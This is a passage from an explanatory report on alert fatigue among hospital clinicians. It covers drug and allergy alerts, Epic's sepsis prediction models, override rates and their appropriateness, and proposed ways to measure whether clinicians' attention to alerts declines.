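# Alert fatigue among clinicians who oversee clinical decision support and sepsis prediction algorithms

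## What warnings do hospital computers give, and what are clinicians supposed to do with them?

Clinical decision support (CDS) is hospital software that gives advice about a particular patient, such as a warning that two drugs interact or a score for the risk of a dangerous illness. It runs inside the electronic health record (EHR), where clinicians read and write patient records and place orders. Hospitals expect doctors and nurses to weigh each warning and decide whether to act on it, but clinicians dismiss most of them. Frequent poor warnings may make clinicians pay less attention to the good ones, a problem called alert fatigue.

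Warnings about drugs and allergies came first, and hospitals have since added scores from predictive models, especially for sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version of Epic's sepsis model and more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first.

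### One admission

Some hospital computer warnings appear when a clinician prescribes a drug. For example, a 70-year-old woman who takes citalopram, an antidepressant, might come in for surgery on a broken hip, and the junior doctor admitting her might order ondansetron for nausea. Before the order goes through, a drug-interaction alert opens in the middle of the screen. Both drugs can lengthen the QT interval, a stretch of the heartbeat on an electrocardiogram, and a long QT interval can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, a study of one such system, also lists prescribing alerts about dose, allergy and the patient's age.

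Next the doctor orders morphine, and a second box opens because the record lists an allergy to opioids. Years ago the patient itched after a dose, and someone entered the itching as an allergy. Itching is a common side effect of opioids and usually not an allergy. For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 people who receive, approve or build alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One clinician complained that an old entry like this comes back with every opioid order, and the prescriber must explain each time that it is not a real allergy. Another had seen allergy warnings about acetaminophen (paracetamol) for patients who had taken it six times during their latest stay. In both cases the software correctly matched the drug against an allergy list that was wrong.

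An hour later, the doctor opens the chart to look up a blood count and sees a third box, a care reminder that nobody has ordered anything to prevent blood clots. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia, who saw reminders about clot prevention, advance care directives and resuscitation plans. The reminders appeared when the doctors were ordering drugs, opened a chart or simply opened the EHR. One doctor pointed out that doctors open a chart for a specific purpose, which is rarely to update the resuscitation plan.

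A potassium result from the day after surgery goes to the doctor's EHR inbox. It doesn't interrupt anyone's work, and it stays there with other results and automated reminders until the doctor reviews it. Many hospitals also send push notifications to clinicians' devices, and *Characterizing Push Notification Volume and Delivery Patterns in Hospital Medicine* raises the possibility that these add to alert fatigue.

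On the third day, the patient develops a urinary infection from her catheter. Her pulse climbs and she seems a little confused. A program has been recalculating her risk of sepsis every 15 minutes since she arrived, and when her score passes the threshold the hospital has set, her nurse or doctor gets a warning. Unlike the drug alerts, this warning isn't triggered by an order.

Bedside alarms are separate from EHR alerts. Monitors, ventilators and infusion pumps sound alarms when a reading leaves its range or equipment fails, and nurses are largely responsible for answering them. In eight intensive care units in Berlin, *The influence of patient characteristics on the alarm rate* found a median of 119 such alarms per patient per day. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, reports that 85–99% are false or clinically unimportant. Bedside alarms resemble EHR alerts,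 and some of the Boston clinicians used "alarm fatigue" for their pop-ups too, but the two reach different people at different times, so figures for one do not apply to the other.

### Pop-ups, flags and overrides

An interruptive alert is a pop-up that stops the clinician's work until they answer or dismiss it. The strictest form is the hard stop, which blocks the next step until the clinician responds. A passive alert shows the same sort of information without interrupting, such as a coloured flag in the chart, an icon beside a name, or a score in a column of the patient list. Designers choose between the two. A reminder about urinary catheter care, for instance, can be a flag in the chart. Khan and Schnipper heard that clinicians who ask for a new alert often do not know this option exists.

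The doctors whom Newton and colleagues interviewed overlooked passive alerts more than pop-ups. Clinicians can also do the same task in so many ways in the EHR that a designer cannot be sure they will ever open the screen that shows the flag. A pop-up avoids this problem by appearing wherever the clinician is working, but it interrupts that work.

Clinicians override an alert when they dismiss it or carry on without doing what it advises. They can sometimes do this with a single click on "cancel" or "acknowledge", but the EHR may require them to choose a reason from a menu, such as that the benefit outweighs the risk or that the patient has tolerated the drug before. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (2019) examined pop-ups at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. Hospital alerts that one click could close stayed open for a median of just over 2 seconds,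 compared with 7.1 seconds for those that needed a menu choice or typed reply. The extra time doesn't necessarily mean that clinicians think more about the alert. One Australian junior doctor said that nobody had explained how to answer the alerts, so "you just choose something that makes sense".

An override can be right or wrong. The doctor is right to override the warning and give the hip patient morphine despite the old entry about itching. The ondansetron warning is less clear-cut. The doctor might check an electrocardiogram and go ahead, switch to another drug, or dismiss the warning without reading it. The log entry can be the same whether the doctor checked the electrocardiogram before going ahead or dismissed the warning unread.

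### Rules and scores

Most of the alerts covered here follow rules that people wrote in advance. For example, a rule might show a warning when a clinician orders drug A for a patient who already takes drug B. A clinician who doubts such an alert can look at the condition that triggered it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists several ways these rules can go wrong: faulty logic, incorrect medical content, or conflicts between two alerts that share a trigger. Changes in clinical recommendations or hospital policy can also break an alert that once worked.

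A sepsis alert can be a rule as well. A common one uses the criteria for the systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS), and fires when a patient meets at least two of four:

- a temperature above 38°C or below 36°C
- a heart rate above 90 beats a minute
- more than 20 breaths a minute, or a low level of carbon dioxide in the blood
- an abnormally high or low white blood cell count, or many immature white cells

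The hip patient could meet two of these criteria on her first evening from pain alone. The Sepsis-3 task force unanimously judged the two-of-four rule unhelpful for identifying sepsis, since many hospital patients meet it without ever having an infection (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016, *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)*). The rule also missed one in eight patients admitted to intensive care in Australia and New Zealand with an infection and a newly failing organ. Even so, SIRS is still used as a first screen, and the current international guideline accepts it for that purpose.

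Developers build a sepsis prediction model from the records of past patients who did and did not develop sepsis, using an algorithm to find which combinations of measurements tended to come first. Wong and colleagues describe both versions of Epic's model. The first, from 2018, is a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each item of patient data by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk. The penalty keeps the weights from growing too large. The second, from 2022, combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it. Both versions give every patient in the emergency department or on the wards a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Because the score combines many measurements, the doctor can't look up a single trigger for it, as they could for a warning about a pair of drugs.

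Each hospital has to choose the score that triggers an alert, and this threshold determines how many sepsis cases the alert will catch and how many patients without sepsis it will flag. The same score can mean different things at different hospitals, partly because each hospital can tune the second version on its own past patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues needed a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. With those settings, a patient who scored 30 would set off an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not in Cleveland or Georgia.

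Frequent scoring can also lead to more alerts, because each new score is another chance to cross the alert threshold. The median patient at Michigan received 93 scores, compared with 11 at MetroHealth, where most visits were short. Careful hospitals first run a new alert in silent mode, hidden from clinicians, to see how often it would fire. At Brigham and Women's, this trial usually lasts a few weeks.

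Studies that test these models mainly use a few measures. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition who are flagged. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition who are not flagged. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are true, and it comes closest to what a clinician experiences at work. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

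### Why sepsis

At least 1.7 million American adults develop sepsis each year, and at least 350,000 of them die in hospital or are discharged to hospice care, according to *About Sepsis*, a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). One in three adults who die in a US hospital had sepsis during that stay.

Sepsis is also hard to recognise early. Its signs include fever, a fast pulse, confusion and shortness of breath, all of which hospital patients have for many other reasons. SCCM's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), the international guideline mentioned above, calls sepsis a clinical diagnosis that no single test should rule in or out.

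The guideline recommends giving antibiotics, ideally within an hour, when sepsis is probable or the patient is in shock. When sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, it allows clinicians to investigate quickly first, then give antibiotics within three hours if the concern persists. An intensive care director quoted in CHEST Physician's *Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation antibiotic stewardship* saw this as a step back from the strict one-hour instruction. The guideline panel rates the certainty of the evidence for all these time limits as very low. Unnecessary antibiotics can cause harms such as severe allergic reactions and *C. difficile* infection of the gut, and they promote antibiotic resistance.

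Prediction is appealing because a warning a few hours ahead would give clinicians time to investigate before they have to treat. The guideline recommends that hospitals screen acutely ill, high-risk patients for sepsis, and rates the evidence for this recommendation as moderate.

The definition of sepsis is less settled than the urgency suggests. Most recent work uses the 2016 definition, Sepsis-3, which describes sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated response to infection. Nobody can measure a "dysregulated response" directly, so Singer and colleagues proposed a working definition of suspected infection plus a rise of at least two points in the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA). SOFA grades six organ systems from 0 to 4. If the hip patient's creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, rises from 0.9 to 2.1 mg/dL, that alone adds two points. About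 one in ten hospital patients with suspected infection and a SOFA score of 2 or more die.

No blood test can show whether clinicians suspected an infection, so researchers infer it from whether someone sent a body fluid for culture and gave antibiotics at around the same time. A patient whose infection nobody suspects therefore never counts as a case. Checking the culture results afterwards doesn't help much, because they come back positive in only 30–40% of sepsis cases.

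The time of onset depends on these conventions. Suppose the hip patient's creatinine result arrives at 6 in the morning, the sepsis alert fires at 10, the doctor sends cultures at noon and the first antibiotic goes in at 2. The alert came four hours late if sepsis began with the failing kidney, but two hours early if it began when the doctor first suspected infection.

Studies also differ on the time allowed between a culture and an antibiotic. Singer and colleagues accept an antibiotic up to 72 hours after the culture, or a culture up to 24 hours after the antibiotic. Wong and colleagues reverse the window, accepting an antibiotic from 72 hours before the culture to 24 hours after it. A patient with cultures on Monday and a first antibiotic on Wednesday would therefore meet Singer's criterion but not Wong's. Some prediction studies still use the older Sepsis-2 definition, which *Machine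 Learning-Based Early Prediction of Sepsis Using Electronic Health Records* describes as infection plus two SIRS criteria. To interpret any claim that a model detects sepsis a certain number of hours in advance, readers need to know which event the hours are counted back from.

### What the clinician is for

An alert is advice, and the clinician decides whether to follow it and is responsible for any order placed in their name. When the sepsis alert fires, a clinician should examine the patient at the bedside and judge how likely an infection is. The clinician then orders cultures, a lactate test and antibiotics, or decides to wait and watch. The guideline suggests that a small team gather at the bedside after a positive screen to do this quickly.

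Hospitals need a person to judge alerts because the record is incomplete. A doctor can find out that a recorded "allergy" was an itch, or that a patient's pulse is fast because their hip hurts. Khan and Schnipper give the example of a patient with severe heart failure whose blood pressure is always around 90/50, a reading that would be alarming in almost anyone else. Their hospital relies on clinicians to tell good alerts from bad, but one of the staff who approve alerts there said colleagues preferred pop-ups because they did not trust clinicians to do the right thing unprompted.

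Estimates of how many alerts clinicians must sort through depend heavily on who is counting and what they count. At Duke, *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* recorded 72,155 pop-ups a month in 2015 and 2016, of which the median clinician saw 12. That figure understates the total burden because it excludes drug-interaction warnings, duplicate-drug warnings and all passive alerts. Few of the pop-ups concerned immediate danger. Patient-safety alerts made up 4.3% of the total, and the most common types asked for missing information or pointed to a forgotten task. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* covered 96 types of alert, most of them for preventive care, and counted a mean of 6.48 per patient encounter. At that rate, a clinician would pass Duke's monthly median on the second patient. EHRIntelligence reported that at 24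 hospitals, just before Covid-19 arrived, 9% of patients set off an Epic sepsis alert on a given day.

Alerts are also spread unevenly among clinicians, which averages don't show. The busiest 5% of Duke's clinicians averaged 169 pop-ups a month and received 41% of the total. Residents (doctors in training) were over-represented in this group.

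## How often do clinicians override alerts, and how often are they right?

Clinicians override most of the drug warnings they see, but estimates of the share vary widely. In *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed 17 publications and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts, an early range that other studies still quote. Only nine of the publications measured overriding, mostly from order logs at single teaching hospitals. At one hospital in the review, doctors overrode 93% of alerts about minor drug interactions but only 27% of those about serious overdoses, well below the range.

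*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%, similar to the earlier range.

Two teams have since averaged override rates for drug-interaction alerts alone. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) analysed 16 studies and found an average of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 85% to 95%. A preprint by O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, puts the average at 79.8%, with an interval of 73.0% to 86.7%.

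Neither average is a reliable guide to the rate at a particular hospital. The 2024 analysis has an I² of 100%, meaning that practically all the variation between its studies reflects real differences in hospitals, alerts and methods rather than chance. The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average, so a single hospital can easily fall outside it. Rates in the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

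Most of these figures come from computer logs, but researchers who watched prescribers at work also saw them dismiss most alerts. In *Drug safety alert generation and overriding* (2009), van der Sijs, Mulder and colleagues spent 25 days observing doctors on two internal medicine wards of a large Dutch hospital and disguised their purpose. About a third of orders raised an alert, and the doctors overrode 91% of the alerts. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (2018), Bell, Garfield and colleagues saw prescribers on three English cardiology wards override 69% of 199 alerts.

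### Rates by type of alert

On the Dutch wards, doctors overrode 98% of drug interaction alerts, 89% of overdose alerts and 80% of duplicate order alerts. They may have accepted duplicate order alerts more often because a duplicate is easy to confirm and cancelling it usually does the patient no harm.

Override rates also depend on how forcefully an alert interrupts. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital that sorted its prescription alerts into three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54%, and reminders stopped 1%. The combined rate was 33%, which is not close to the rate for any single level.

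Clinicians may also respond to what they know about the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings about ibuprofen-type painkillers for patients whose genetic tests showed that they break these drugs down slowly. Emergency clinicians overrode 4% of the warnings, while family and internal medicine doctors overrode 52%. Clinicians overrode 60% of warnings for patients with a record of earlier use of such painkillers and about 4% (calculated from the study's counts) for all other patients.

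Override rates can also rise over time. At one Boston hospital in van der Sijs's review, the override rate for definite allergy matches rose from 49% to 73% in five years. Pharmaceutical Press' *What is alert fatigue in healthcare?* (2026) describes a study of more than 611,000 allergy alerts at two US hospitals, where the override rate rose to around 88% over a decade. Clinicians there overrode repeated alerts more often than first-time ones.

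### Judging the overrides

Some researchers review patients' charts to judge whether clinicians were right to override alerts, since the override rate alone can't show this. They usually write criteria for each type of alert, and two reviewers, often pharmacists, apply them separately to a sample of overrides. For an allergy override, the reviewers might check what reaction was recorded and whether the patient has taken the drug since. An override that meets the criteria counts as appropriate.

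The table below shows three of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed. The first figure in each cell is the share of alerts that clinicians overrode, and the second is the share of those overrides that reviewers judged appropriate. A dash means the review gives no separate figures.

| Type of alert | Outpatients, 2009–2011 | Hospital inpatients, 2009–2012 | Intensive care, 2016–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
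| Drug allergy | 77%; 92% | 82%; 97% | 84%; 83% |
| Drug interaction | 60%; 12% | 68%; 62% | 92%; 82% |
| Duplicate drug | 29%; 82% | 52%; 98% | – |
| Kidney function | 78%; 12% | – | 97%; 88% |
| Patient's age | 79%; 39% | – | 2%; 14% |

Reviewers approved about half of all the overrides they judged in the outpatient study, 60% in the inpatient study and 82% in the intensive care study.

Reviewers agree with clinicians most consistently about overrides of allergy alerts. Slight, Beeler and Seger (2016) examined more than 150,000 allergy alerts in one health system, where clinicians overrode 81% for inpatients and 77% for outpatients. Independent reviewers judged over 96% of the overrides appropriate.

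The age alerts in intensive care had the opposite pattern. Clinicians hardly ever overrode them, but reviewers usually thought the overrides were wrong. These alerts covered only drugs that the software listed as contraindicated for older patients, so clinicians probably had less reason to ignore them.

The kidney alerts show how the quality of alerts can affect these figures. Adrian Wong, Amato and Seger (2017) had also studied intensive care at the same hospital a few years earlier, in *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides*. Poly and colleagues list only 27% of the kidney overrides in that earlier study as appropriate, compared with 88% in the later one. Between the two studies, the hospital replaced its home-grown record system with a commercial one. The old system's kidney alerts were closely tailored and did not cover electrolytes such as potassium.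 In the new system, half of the overrides concerned electrolytes, and reviewers considered those alerts clinically insignificant. The share of overrides judged appropriate therefore rose largely because the new system produced more alerts that clinicians were right to override.

Clinicians don't necessarily override more serious alerts less often. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* cites a study of high-priority interaction alerts at another centre, where clinicians overrode 87.3% of alerts in the most severe category. Reviewers judged only one of those 193 overrides appropriate, compared with about 69% of a sample of overrides of the other high-priority alerts. More than half of all the alerts warned about combining ondansetron with another drug that lengthens the QT interval, the same kind of warning as the hip patient's. Clinicians overrode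 96.5% of those.

### Reviewers who disagree

Two reviewers in the same study rarely disagree. Poly and colleagues report kappa values of 0.79 to 0.97, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. These reviewers were applying criteria their own team had set beforehand. Their high agreement shows that they applied the criteria consistently, but another team might have chosen different ones.

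Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied 24,849 drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Reviewers examined eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and judged 68.2% of those overrides appropriate.

The outpatient study in the table covered the same three years, with the same 60% override rate for interactions and almost the same number of interaction alerts, so both studies seem to have drawn on the same pool of alerts. Its reviewers approved only 12% of the interaction overrides they examined. The heaviest overriders look far better than that, although one would expect them to look worse than average. Sampling may explain some of the gap, but the two teams probably used different standards.

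In the studies that Poly and colleagues tabulate, reviewers judged from 0% to 84% of overrides of interaction alerts appropriate, though the review's summary gives the upper limit as 95%. The 0% is based on only 15 overrides, and clinicians had given "inaccurate warning" as the reason for all of them.

A correct alert is also sometimes confused with a correct response to it. Van der Sijs and colleagues call an alert appropriate if it is true and current for the patient, but they note that it may still be of no use to the doctor, for example because the patient already tolerates the drug combination or there is no good alternative. In one primary care study, reviewers agreed with 95.6% of doctors' overrides of valid alerts. Poly and colleagues list the same study at 63.5% appropriate. That may be the share of alerts that were valid, since van der Sijs and colleagues give the remainder, 36.5%,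 as one of two figures for false alerts in the studies that checked.

### A worked case: drugs the patient has already had

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that prescribers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 drug allergy alerts they received in 2023. The alerts concerned 9,111 patients, or about 11 per patient on average, and more than half were for opioids. Itching was the most common reaction listed in the overridden alerts, followed by rash and nausea.

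The software checks each new order against the patient's allergy list, first for the same drug, then for one in the same class, and then for one in a wider group that might cause a similar reaction. A recorded morphine allergy can therefore trigger an alert for codeine, and a recorded allergy to the antibiotic Bactrim can trigger one for furosemide, a diuretic. Only 9.7% of the alerts involved the same drug as the one on the allergy list.

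Masud and colleagues then checked which drugs the patients had received. In 70% of alerts, the hospital had already given the patient the drug that triggered the warning. In 52% of all alerts, it had done so after someone recorded the allergy. In 56% of all alerts, the patient received a further dose under a new order after 2023.

From this, Masud and colleagues estimate that the hospital could safely suppress 52–70% of its allergy alerts. The lower figure has better support because the other 18 percentage points come from patients with no recorded dose after the allergy entry, whose earlier dose may have caused the reaction.

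Even the 52% figure assumes that patients tolerated the drug if the administration record shows they received it. The researchers did not check whether a reaction followed. Some patients may have received it under a desensitisation protocol, in which staff give gradually increasing doses to someone who is allergic. A few drugs, such as the antibiotic vancomycin, can also cause a reaction in someone who tolerated them before. On the other hand, the hospital's records leave out doses given elsewhere, so the study may have missed some patients who tolerate the drug.

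Masud and colleagues' data give little support to their hypothesis that in most cases the prescriber knew the patient had tolerated the drug. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when there was no record of it. The override rate also varied little with the severity of the recorded reaction, at 98.5% for potentially life-threatening reactions, such as anaphylaxis, and 98.9% for the rest. If prescribers were relying on the patient's history, the rates should differ much more, as they did for the painkiller alerts.

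The reasons prescribers chose don't help much in judging whether the overrides were right. The most common was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", at 42.8%. Prescribers said the allergy information was incorrect in only 0.4% of overrides, though many of the entries probably were incorrect. Physicians at the hospital told the researchers informally that false alerts are so frequent that they expect them and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default.

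Most of these overrides were probably right. But the prescribers might have clicked through just the same if the allergy had been real.

### Harm after an override

Few overrides lead to an adverse drug event (an injury caused by a medicine). In three early studies that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed, these events followed 2.3% to 6% of overrides. Two of the studies also assessed whether the events were preventable. Preventable events followed 0.8% of overrides in one study and none in the other.

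Later studies in intensive care compared the harm that followed appropriate and inappropriate overrides. *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose‑Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Adrian Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018) followed patients whose clinicians had overridden a high-dose warning. Poly and colleagues report its results as 5.0 adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones.

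The same group's broader study, which supplies the table's intensive care figures, found a wider gap, with 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an event were about six times higher for inappropriate overrides. These patients also spent 2.25 days longer in intensive care.

The sixfold figure is based on only 56 events, and reviewers thought that 52 of them might have had another cause. Most of the serious events were lengthened QT intervals on the electrocardiogram, and the researchers counted any reading above 500 milliseconds as an event, whether or not the patient had symptoms.

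They had also used the patient's QT interval before treatment to help decide whether an override was appropriate. Patients who started with a long interval were therefore more likely to have an override classed as inappropriate, and presumably more likely to pass 500 milliseconds whatever the doctor did. The statistical adjustment did not include the starting interval, so part of the association may come from how the study defined an inappropriate override.

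Overriding an alert can still be dangerous. One patient arrived with an interval of 535 milliseconds and was taking ritonavir, an antiviral. A clinician overrode an interaction alert to add trazodone, an antidepressant, while the patient was receiving quetiapine for agitation. The patient had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later. Reviewers judged the event possibly related to the override.

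Poly and colleagues count five studies in which inappropriate overrides increased harm. That count seems too high, because one of the five is the early allergy study in which, according to van der Sijs and colleagues, none of the adverse events was preventable. The evidence is consistent with inappropriate overrides being riskier than appropriate ones, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how much harm they cause.

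### What the percentages count

Repeated alerts can inflate an override rate. Suppose the hip patient's doctors order opioids nine times during her stay, override the alert about her old itching entry each time, and then heed one warning about a dangerous overdose. Their override rate is 90%, even though they saw only two distinct warnings and were right about both. Similarly, at the Dutch hospital, 20 drug pairs accounted for 76% of all interaction overrides, so the overall rate mostly reflected a small set of alerts.

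Some alerts appear before the clinician can sensibly act on them. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to verify a new patient's home medicines. Pharmacists and physicians share the task, and the alert fires if the physician opens the task before the pharmacist has finished. The physician has good reason to dismiss the alert, but the log still records an override. Passive alerts cause a similar problem because clinicians can leave them unanswered without deciding anything. The intensive care study avoided this by including only alerts that prescribers had to respond to before continuing with the order.

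Accepting an alert may not change the patient's treatment. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* found that many physicians who seemed to accept an alert later placed the same order again, so it counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override. A log that treats each alert separately would record one acceptance and one override, although the patient got the drug.

According to Pharmaceutical Press, only 28 of the 382 alerts examined in that study (7%) were clinically appropriate. But the researchers had drawn their cases from 20 frequently overridden alerts, which they expected to be less relevant than most, so the 7% doesn't represent the hospital's alerts as a whole.

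Clinicians can also respond to an alert without following its advice. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* tested a pop-up for outpatients with bacterial sinusitis. It fired 3,037 times, and clinicians bypassed it 58 times, or about 2%. The share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%, but 70% still did not get it, so the bypass rate alone would overstate how well the alert worked.

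*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* notes that an alert logged as overridden may still have prompted the doctor to order a follow-up electrocardiogram. This may help explain why 88.4% of the prescribers surveyed in that study rated the system as at least moderately useful despite overriding so many of its alerts. "Will monitor" is one of the most common reasons clinicians give for overriding, but Poly and colleagues found no confirmation that they had monitored the patients.

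An overall override rate depends on the mix of alerts. The lowest rate in the review by Poly and colleagues, 46.2%, comes from the inpatient study in the table. Clinicians in that study overrode the three types of alert shown there 52% to 82% of the time, so they must have overridden the other alerts, about age, kidney function and drugs outside the hospital's approved list, much less often.

### What a 90% override rate means

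A 90% override rate means that the alerts rarely led clinicians to change the order on the spot. Counting the good warnings they missed also requires knowing how many overrides were wrong.

Of every 100 interaction alerts in intensive care, clinicians followed about 8 and overrode about 92. If the overrides that experts reviewed were typical, about 75 of the 92 were appropriate and 17 were not. Even if all 8 accepted alerts were good ones, only about 25 of the 100 alerts deserved a response, and clinicians acted on no more than a third of those.

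A lower override rate isn't necessarily safer. In the outpatient study, clinicians overrode 60 of every 100 interaction alerts, and only about 7 of those 60 overrides were appropriate by the study's strict criteria. The outpatient doctors accepted five times as many alerts per 100 as the intensive care doctors, but still made about three times as many overrides that reviewers considered wrong. The two teams of reviewers may have used quite different standards, so this comparison doesn't show that the outpatient doctors were worse.

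A high override rate doesn't mean that clinicians aren't reading the alerts. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* examined a hospital where, to override an alert, doctors had to contact a pharmacist, hear the detailed reasons against the drug combination and obtain a password that changed daily. They still overrode 65.3% of the alerts, and did so knowingly, whether or not they were right.

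Alerts may do some good even when clinicians override nearly all of them, because a few important warnings can matter more than hundreds of trivial ones. Pharmaceutical Press cites an estimate that alerts on 279,476 prescriptions probably prevented 402 adverse drug events, about one for every 700 alerts. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a US evidence review, found that ordering systems with medication alerts were associated with fewer medication errors and adverse drug events. It rated the evidence as moderate for errors and low for adverse events.

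The benefit of drug interaction alerts is less certain. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* calls their impact on patients unproven, and a search covering 1990 to 2024 found only eight studies that compared care with and without them. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed examined clinical outcomes. Override rates don't show whether alerts help patients. They also can't establish that clinicians have alert fatigue, because a perfectly attentive doctor would dismiss 90% of alerts if 90% of them were wrong.

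## What is alert fatigue, and what causes it?

Alert fatigue is a decline in clinicians' proper attention to alerts, caused by too many alerts or too many irrelevant ones. Showing that a hospital has it requires evidence that clinicians neglect alerts they should heed, and that they do so because of the number or quality of the alerts.

Few researchers have tried to measure alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, looked for measures of it in 22 systematic reviews. They had expected the reviews to state how to tell whether alert fatigue is present, but only one did, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Twelve reviews reported the number of alerts, ten reported override rates, and only three reported how many overrides were appropriate.

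The number of alerts is a weak measure of alert fatigue because it is also the suspected cause. Researchers who measure fatigue this way cannot test whether more alerts lead to more fatigue.

### Measuring it

Ray and colleagues argue that comparing override rates across types of alert can help show whether clinicians are fatigued. A fatigued clinician dismisses all alerts alike, so the rates should be similarly high for every type, and the most relevant alerts should have the most wrong overrides. If the rates differ widely, clinicians are still telling alerts apart, and wrong overrides of one type more likely come from misjudging its importance or from poor design.

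Their example is the outpatient study from 2009–2011 in the table above. Clinicians overrode interaction alerts less often than allergy or age alerts, yet reviewers approved few of the interaction overrides. Ray and colleagues suggest that these clinicians may have underestimated interaction alerts in particular. If so, the hospital should show more clearly how severe an interaction is. Making the alerts more specific, a common answer to alert fatigue, might help less and could remove warnings that patients need.

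Similar override rates across alert types don't always indicate fatigue, because the rates would also be similar if every type were equally useless. At the Alabama hospital described earlier, prescribers overrode nearly every allergy alert, however severe the recorded reaction. This may not have been fatigue, because most of the patients had already received the drug, so an attentive prescriber would have overridden most of the alerts too.

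Ray and colleagues propose tracking the rate of appropriate responses to alerts over time. Reviewers would judge whether clinicians were right to accept or override each alert, and researchers would establish a baseline rate. A statistically significant and lasting fall from that baseline, after adjusting for other influences such as seasonal workload, would indicate alert fatigue. The size of the fall would show how severe the fatigue was.

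An invented example shows how tracking appropriate responses differs from tracking overrides. Suppose a new alert fires 100 times a month, and 30 of the warnings deserve action. At first, clinicians act on 24 of the 30 useful warnings and 10 of the 70 useless ones, so they override 66 warnings and respond appropriately to 84. A year later, they override 76, an increase of ten percentage points. If they have learned to recognise the useless warnings, they might act on the same 24 useful ones and no others, and so respond appropriately to 94. If they have instead stopped paying attention, they might act on 14 useful warnings and 10 useless ones, and so respond appropriately to only 74.

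Ray and colleagues call their measure hypothetical and say that it needs testing. It would be expensive, since experts would have to review responses every month. Different teams of reviewers can also apply very different standards. The measure needs a baseline too, and doctors who have dismissed pop-ups for years may have no record from before the fatigue set in.

### Overload, desensitisation and reasoned disregard

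Even a proven decline in attention could have several causes. One is overload, when clinicians have more information than they can process in the time available. The junior doctor admitting the hip patient might handle one pop-up properly, but not five while a nurse is paging about someone else. If overload is the cause, clinicians should respond less often when several alerts arrive together, when patients are complicated and when they are busy. They should respond less to good alerts as well as bad ones, and their attention should recover on a quiet day.

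Desensitisation means that clinicians respond less to an alert simply because they have seen it many times. A doctor who notices a reminder about clot prevention in the first week barely sees it by the third month, even if it is right every time. Response rates should therefore start high for each new alert and fall over time, and a new colour or layout should raise them again for a while.

Reasoned disregard means that clinicians ignore an alert because they have learned from experience that it is usually useless. Their responses should then depend on how often the alert has helped. They might heed an accurate alert for years, but a new design would not make them heed an inaccurate one. This can still harm patients. If an allergy alert is right once in 50 times, a doctor who dismisses it on sight will be correct 49 times and miss the one real allergy.

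These explanations can all be true at once, and they overlap. For instance, a useless alert takes time to dismiss, so it adds to overload as well as teaching clinicians to expect little from alerts.

### More alerts, or the same ones again?

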